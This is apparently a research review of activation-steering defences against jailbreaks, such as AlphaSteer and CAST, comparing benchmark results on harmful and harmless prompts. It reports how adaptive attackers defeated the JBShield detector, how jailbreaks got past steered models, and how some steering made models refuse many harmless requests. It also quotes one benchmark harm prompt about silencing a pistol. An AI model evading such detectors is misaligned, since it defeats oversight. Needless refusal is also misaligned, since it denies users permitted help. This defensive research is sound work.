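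An area below 0.5 means that the harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones. For Llama, the area was 0.09 against StrongREJECT, one of the three harmful sets. The researchers conclude that the score reflects how prompts are put together rather than whether they are harmful, and describe it as a comparison with a chosen set of benign prompts. They tested neither a linear direction nor a projection, so the collapse may be specific to entropy. Even so, it shows that strong results against routine prompts can't be taken as evidence of harm detection.

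Linear directions may do better near the boundary. Llorente-Saguer's high areas under the curve on XSTest suggest this, but the probes from Wang, Wei and colleagues wrongly flagged many of the same questions. The choice of prompts may also matter, because Llorente-Saguer used JailbreakBench's harmful prompts but not its harmless ones, on which the entropy score failed.

Jailbreaks also don't occupy a single region that a detector could learn. *TERM* (2026) mapped the activations of several jailbreak families in Llama-3.1-8B alongside four sets of harmless prompts. Some families formed distinct clusters, while others overlapped with one another or lay close to harmless prompts, and the arrangement changed with the harmless set. Like the maps of Vicuna's activations, these maps are weak evidence about overlap in the full space.

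Attackers can also look for the gaps deliberately. Derya and Sunar later showed in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) that JBShield, FrameShield's main competitor in the GoalFrameBench tests, failed against an attacker who adapted to it. But Liu, He and colleagues report that a detector combining their classifiers from several layers kept more than 94% accuracy against attackers who knew how it worked, while moderation of the model's output fell below 70%.

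### Why separability is not enough

Harmful prompts can be easy to separate from ordinary harmless ones even when they have no component outside benign variation. In the three-dimensional example, harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 5 on the framing axis. Suppose harmful prompts are much blunter, so they average −15 on that axis with the same spread, and don't differ on the other axes. Their average is three standard deviations from the harmless average, so a detector on the framing axis would have an area under the ROC curve of 0.983 and catch about 75% of harmful prompts at 1% false alarms. These figures are close to those that Llorente-Saguer measured. But the projection would remove the entire difference, because it removes the framing axis.

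A difference can also survive the projection intact but be too small to detect reliably. This would happen if harmful prompts averaged 0.3 on the quiet axis, where harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5. To be useful, the difference must also be large compared with what the projection leaves of harmless prompts, including unfamiliar kinds.

Llorente-Saguer found that the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts was at an average angle of 82 degrees to the leading direction of benign variation, which is nearly a right angle. This is only weak evidence in favor of the projection, for two reasons.

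The harm direction overlaps with the leading direction of benign variation more than chance would predict. Almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a space with about a thousand dimensions, and in the same models the harm direction was on average 88 degrees from a random one. At 82 degrees from the leading benign direction, the harm direction has about 2% of its squared length along that direction, compared with about 0.1% or less for a random direction.

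The other reason is that a single direction is a tiny part of the benign subspace, which has about 1,638 dimensions in AlphaSteer's version for Llama-3.1-8B. A direction could be at 82 degrees to each of 50 mutually orthogonal benign directions and still lie almost entirely in the space they span, because each would account for about 2% of its squared length.

Llorente-Saguer also tried a detector that used no harmful examples and measured only the angle between a prompt's activation and the average harmless one. Its area ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 across the 12 models, and it caught at most about 1% of harmful prompts when it flagged 1% of harmless ones. So harmful prompts were not generally at an unusual angle to the harmless average, even though a fitted direction separated them well. Projecting out benign variation is a different method, because it ignores the directions in which harmless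 prompts vary most, but this result is a reason to doubt that the length of the remainder would be enough by itself to detect harmful intent.

### The missing measurement

No published paper appears to report how much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts survives the projection. If d is the mean difference and P the projection matrix, the surviving share is ‖Pd‖²/‖d‖². At their usual cutoff, Sheng and colleagues keep 60% of the dimensions, so a random direction would keep about 60% of its squared length. If d kept well below 60%, that would mean harmful intent lies mostly in the directions that harmless prompts use.

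Sheng and colleagues report how much of a harmless activation lies inside the benign subspace, but they don't report this for malicious prompts. Their plots of steering vector lengths can't substitute for that measurement, because the lengths also depend on a regression fitted to make the vectors long for malicious prompts. AlphaSteer's high refusal rates show that the projection leaves something in malicious activations that a linear map can use, but this may be the format of the attacks rather than harmful intent.

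FrameShield, the detector from Farzam and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test because it scores what remains after removing benign variation. But it removes that variation from a learned vector that represents the prompt's framing, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether the goal remains after the same removal in the original activation.

The surviving share would not answer the question alone. In the three-dimensional example, only 36% of the squared length of the difference survives, yet the plain harmful request goes from 1.2 to 6 standard deviations above the harmless average, because the projection removes even more of the harmless variation. A full test would therefore also compare detection before and after the projection, using the same detector and a fixed false-alarm rate. The attack prompts should include wrapped jailbreaks, and the harmless prompts should include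 innocent requests in the same wrappers. The sin θ calculation could then use a measured angle between harmful intent and the benign subspace.

Most of the materials for this test already exist. Sheng and colleagues have released code that computes P for Llama-3.1-8B, and Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench on the same model. Projecting the original prompts and their rewrites would show whether the remainder still separates the two when they share grammar and differ only in what they ask for.

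## Whether benign behaviour stays intact: independent tests

A projection defence should also preserve a model's responses to harmless prompts. In AlphaSteer's original tests, models' scores on harmless tasks hardly changed. Two other research groups have since tested it on different prompts. One found that AlphaSteer did less damage than steering every prompt, but still made one model refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts in the test. The other found that a simpler method reduced unwanted output more, with a similar loss of ability.

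### Testing around a confirmed failure

*PatchBench* treats a defence as a repair. When a model has given a harmful answer to a prompt, the repair should stop it from answering that prompt and its close variants without affecting its answers to similar harmless prompts. The test therefore needs prompts that the model actually answered harmfully.

To find them, the researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets, kept 15,314 and ran these through eight open models. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful answers and refusals, flagged 6,380 cases in which a model had given unsafe help. A language model ranked these cases by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50. The two failures they print are plain requests with no story around them, so the benchmark may be a weak test of defence against elaborate wrappers.

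Another language model, Mistral Large, then wrote 29 related prompts for each failure:

- 19 harmful variants, which keep the intent but change the surface. They include paraphrases, French and Spanish translations, and versions with different punctuation or spelling mistakes.
- Five harmless prompts with the same structure, including any multiple-choice options, but an innocent goal.
- Five harmless prompts that reuse the main harmful words in an innocent or informational question.

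One of the failures is a request for five ways to make a pistol fire silently with common tools, including a list of materials. A harmless request with the same structure might be for five ways to stop a door squeaking, also with a list of materials. A harmless question with some of the same words might be why pistols are so loud.

The benchmark has two scores. Harmful-neighbour correction is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the steered model refuses. Benign-neighbour preservation is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse. With 50 failures per model, the preservation score is calculated from about 500 prompts, so one percentage point is about five prompts.

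The preservation scores use WildGuard to classify responses as refusals or non-refusals. Its labels matched the majority vote of three people on 92.6% of 202 responses. It missed refusals more often than it labelled other responses as refusals, so true preservation is probably slightly lower than the scores. The scores also count any answer that isn't a refusal as preserved, however bad the answer is.

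### AlphaSteer against other steering methods

The researchers compared AlphaSteer with three other methods on four models. AST adds a refusal vector to every prompt, and CAST adds the same vector only when a condition is met. AdaSteer adds one vector that pushes toward refusal and another that counteracts it on harmless prompts, and sets both strengths from the prompt's position along a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction. Each cell gives correction, then preservation:

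| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

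AlphaSteer beat CAST on both scores on all four models. Its preservation score was 26 to 66 points higher than AST's, although AST refused many more harmful prompts on Mistral and Gemma. The comparison is cleanest on Llama, where AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and AST all refused about 88% of harmful prompts. On that model, AlphaSteer refused 26% of the harmless prompts, AdaSteer 35% and AST 52%.

On Mistral, AdaSteer scored slightly higher than AlphaSteer on both measures. On Gemma, it refused 22 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than AlphaSteer but scored eight points lower on preservation.

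On Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, AlphaSteer's preservation fell by 3.4 to 4.4 points, or about 17 to 22 prompts. A few failures could account for a loss that small, because the ten harmless prompts around each failure resemble one another. On Llama it fell by 23.3 points, or well over 100 prompts, which is too many to attribute to chance. Preservation on Llama was almost the same, at 73.2, when GPT-4o wrote the related prompts instead of Mistral Large, so the loss doesn't depend on Mistral Large's writing style.

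They also tested Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. Of the four methods, AlphaSteer had the highest correction score (79.7) and the lowest preservation score (74.8). AST, which did the most damage on the smaller models, scored 94.5 on preservation but only 62.5 on correction, probably because it ran at a low strength. The scores therefore partly reflect the strength the researchers chose for each method.

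This result partly answers a question Sheng and colleagues left open, whether AlphaSteer works on larger models. AlphaSteer still blocks most harmful prompts, but it can also refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts that resemble them.

### General knowledge

The researchers also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with five solved examples in each prompt. The first row gives each model's accuracy without steering, and the others give the change in percentage points:

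| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | −4.9 | −10.3 | −2.5 | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | −2.5 | −11.9 | −5.8 | −4.0 |
| AST | −20.8 | −21.6 | −6.2 | −17.2 |
| CAST | −3.4 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

AlphaSteer again did less damage than AST, but more than CAST on every model. This is probably because CAST leaves the model unchanged unless its condition triggers. AlphaSteer adds a push in proportion to each prompt's score, so a harmless prompt with a small score still gets a small push, which can be enough to change an answer.

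CAST's good MMLU results do not carry over to maths. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026, *ALTSTEER*) ran CAST on two of the models that Sheng and colleagues had used and found the same collapse. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. With AdaSteer, Llama kept almost all of its maths accuracy, but Qwen's fell to 7.4%.

Kwon and colleagues propose a more cautious condition for steering. They average the alignment between a prompt's activation and the refusal direction across layers, and steer only if the average is positive. Their method kept both models' scores on harmless tasks within two points of the originals. But the condition missed about a quarter of harmful prompts on Llama, leaving only the model's own refusal training to block them. They did not test AlphaSteer.

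AlphaSteer reduced preservation most on Llama, which lost the least on MMLU. Mistral and Gemma lost little preservation but about ten points on MMLU, so neither test can replace the other.

One cause may be the way the researchers tuned AlphaSteer. They chose the settings by averaging success on the original failures, the harmful variants, and the two kinds of harmless prompt. They didn't include MMLU, so the tuning could accept a strength that damaged general knowledge. They chose a strength of 1.3 for Mistral, compared with 0.15 to 0.5 for the other three models. (They list these values as negative, presumably because of a sign convention in their code.) A higher strength enlarges every push, including the small ones on harmless prompts. But Gemma had the lowest strength and lost as much as Mistral, so strength can't be the whole explanation.

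### Why Llama refused harmless prompts with a familiar structure

AlphaSteer made Llama refuse few of the harmless prompts that reused harmful words, but many of those that kept the structure of a harmful request. The two groups are the same size, so if preservation fell by 23.3 points overall, the losses in the two groups add up to about 47 points. For example, a loss of 5 points on the prompts that reused words would mean a loss of about 42 on those that kept the structure.

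Gaps in the benign sample could explain this pattern, although the researchers did not test that explanation. The sample combined Alpaca's general instructions with Coconot's prompts about declining requests. Coconot probably contains many sensitive words, which would place innocent uses of those words inside the benign subspace. Prompts laid out like the benchmark's failures, for instance with a block of answer options, may be rarer in both datasets, in which case the projection would not remove the layout.

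A remainder leads to refusal only if it resembles what the regression learned from malicious prompts. Here it probably did, because the researchers fitted the regression to harmful prompts from their own benchmark. Suppose these prompts have a value of 3 on the quiet axis of the three-dimensional example, 2 from the layout and 1 from the intent. The regression multiplies the value by 1/3, so a harmful prompt scores 1. A harmless prompt with the same layout has a value of 2, so it scores 2/3 and gets two-thirds of the full push.

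There are other possible explanations:

- **The benign sample may have been too small.** The researchers don't give its size. When Sheng and colleagues cut their own sample to 3,000 prompts, the share of XSTest's alarming-sounding but safe questions that Llama answered fell from 91.2% to 58%, while accuracy on grade-school maths fell only from 84% to 78%. A small sample should therefore hurt prompts with alarming words most, but Llama handled those well in the new test.
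- **The activations may not match.** The researchers left out the marker that opens the model's turn when they collected training activations. If the marker was present when the model answered, the sampled activations came from a slightly different point in the text. But the researchers used the same procedure for all four models, and only Llama lost much preservation.
- **Llama's prompts may be harder.** Each model has its own set of failures, and 58% of Llama's concern cyberattacks. AdaSteer and CAST also had their lowest preservation on Llama. A harmless version of a hacking request may still ask for similar code.

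The last explanation and the coverage explanation could both be true. Measuring how much of each structural prompt's activation lies inside the benign subspace would help to separate them. The researchers could also add structural prompts to the benign sample and see whether the refusals stop. But adding them might let some attacks through, because harmful prompts with the same layout would also lose part of their remainder.

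A lower strength would probably not have solved the problem. The tuning already took structural prompts into account, so on the validation data a lower strength would have increased the harmful prompts answered by at least as much as the harmless ones.

### Comparison with the original results

Only Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies. The two groups used the same regression penalty and effectively the same steering strength, 0.5. They differed in the layers they steered, the malicious prompts they used for the regression, and the test prompts. The newer benign sample also lacked the original's maths problems, but Sheng and colleagues saw no loss on Llama when they left these out.

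The original tests and *PatchBench* gave similar results where they overlap. AlphaSteer lowered Llama's XSTest score by 1.2 points in the original tests, and *PatchBench* also found a small loss on harmless prompts that reuse harmful words, which are like XSTest's questions. The share of harmful prompts refused was also similar, at 91.9% in the original tests and 87.7% in *PatchBench*. The large loss came from harmless prompts structured like harmful ones, which the original tests didn't include. So the original figures are probably accurate for the prompts they cover, but they don't show how AlphaSteer behaves on harmless prompts in general.

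### A gate learned from 32 examples

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compared AlphaSteer with its own method, DSAS, on a different task, stopping models from writing toxic text. DSAS leaves the steering vector as it is and learns when to apply it. For each layer, it averages the activations over each training sentence, reduces the averages to their first five principal components, and trains a classifier on these to separate toxic sentences from harmless ones. As the model writes, the classifier scores each token from 0 to 1, and DSAS multiplies the steering by that score.

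AlphaSteer discards the principal components along which harmless prompts vary most, while DSAS keeps only those along which a mixture of toxic and harmless sentences varies most.

The researchers used 32 toxic sentences, 32 harmless ones to define the desired behaviour, and 32 more harmless ones to show the classifier what to leave alone. They varied the steering strength of every method and chose the setting with the least toxicity, provided that it reduced MMLU accuracy by no more than 3% and increased perplexity on Wikipedia text by no more than 5%. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output in per cent:

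| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Steering vector on every token | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Same vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

DSAS beat AlphaSteer on all three models, and even the plain vector beat AlphaSteer on two. DSAS kept its lead across the range of strengths, and the lead was largest on Qwen2.5-7B.

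The researchers attribute this to overfitting. AlphaSteer's matrix has about d² entries per layer, where d is the length of an activation, while DSAS learns about d numbers. They argue that 32 examples are too few to fit such a matrix, especially in models with longer activations.

The parameter count is misleading, however, because AlphaSteer's matrix reduces to the refusal direction and a list of d weights. The regression therefore learns about as many numbers per layer as DSAS does.

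The small benign sample is a more likely cause. Even if AlphaSteer used both harmless sets, 64 sentences span at most 64 directions. AlphaSteer's usual cutoff assigns 40% of directions to the benign subspace, or many hundreds in these models. If the researchers kept that cutoff, all but 64 of those directions would have had an eigenvalue of zero, and the choice among zero-eigenvalue directions would have been arbitrary. The projection would then protect few of the directions that new harmless text uses. Sheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they cut their sample below the number of dimensions.

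The comparison is therefore good evidence that AlphaSteer is a poor choice for a defender with a few dozen examples, the situation DSAS is designed for. It doesn't show which method would work better with 14,000 harmless prompts. Toxic writing is also a different problem from jailbreaks, where the attacker tries to make a harmful prompt look harmless. DSAS makes mistakes too, with its classifiers right on 76% to 80% of 600 new comments.

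### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering in the opposite direction, to make models refuse fewer harmless prompts. They distinguish three kinds of specificity that steering should have. General specificity means that unrelated abilities, such as fluency and maths, stay intact. Control specificity means that behaviour close to the target stays intact, so here the model still refuses harmful requests. Robust specificity means that this nearby behaviour also stays intact on unfamiliar or adversarial prompts.

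One study tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. General abilities mostly held up, and so did refusal of plain harmful requests. But when a jailbreak preceded the same requests, the steered models were less safe than the originals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe responses to jailbreaks fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%, depending on the method. One method constrains its steering vector to be orthogonal to the true refusal direction. This protected refusal of plain harmful requests, but the share of safe responses to jailbreaks still fell by 25 percentage points.

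For AlphaSteer, the behaviour close to the target is answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest measures this on plain questions. The harmless prompts structured like harmful requests are closer to a test of robust specificity, and the largest loss on Llama occurred on them.

Steering for harmless purposes can also weaken safety. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found that steering vectors learned from harmless data made jailbreaks more successful, whether the vectors were meant to make models more compliant or to make them write in JSON.

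Combining such a vector with AlphaSteer could also disrupt the projection. If a developer adds the vector v before a layer that AlphaSteer steers, and the layers in between hardly change it, the remainder of every prompt, harmless or harmful, becomes Ph + Pv. The extra Pv could raise or lower all the scores. To avoid this, the developer would have to collect the benign sample with v already added.

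### What the null-space guarantee promises

Even in the ideal case, the proof by Sheng and colleagues covers only the sampled activations and linear combinations of them, though they conclude from it that the steering matrix produces "a zero steering term for every benign activation". The algebra does not identify new prompts as harmless, so a harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind can have a remainder of any size.

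The losses in the independent tests therefore don't contradict the guarantee. A harmless prompt with a large remainder can get a push strong enough to cause a refusal, which is probably what happened to the structural prompts on Llama. A smaller push can change the model's answer without causing a refusal. Either could explain the MMLU losses, because refusals and wrong answers both lower accuracy, and the researchers report only accuracy on that test.

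A defender can look for such prompts before turning the defence on. AlphaSteer computes a score for each activation, and the defender can record these scores for ordinary users' prompts without steering the model. The defence would be most likely to refuse the harmless prompts with high scores. The defender can add these prompts to the benign sample, recompute the projection, and check that the defence still catches the attacks it caught before.
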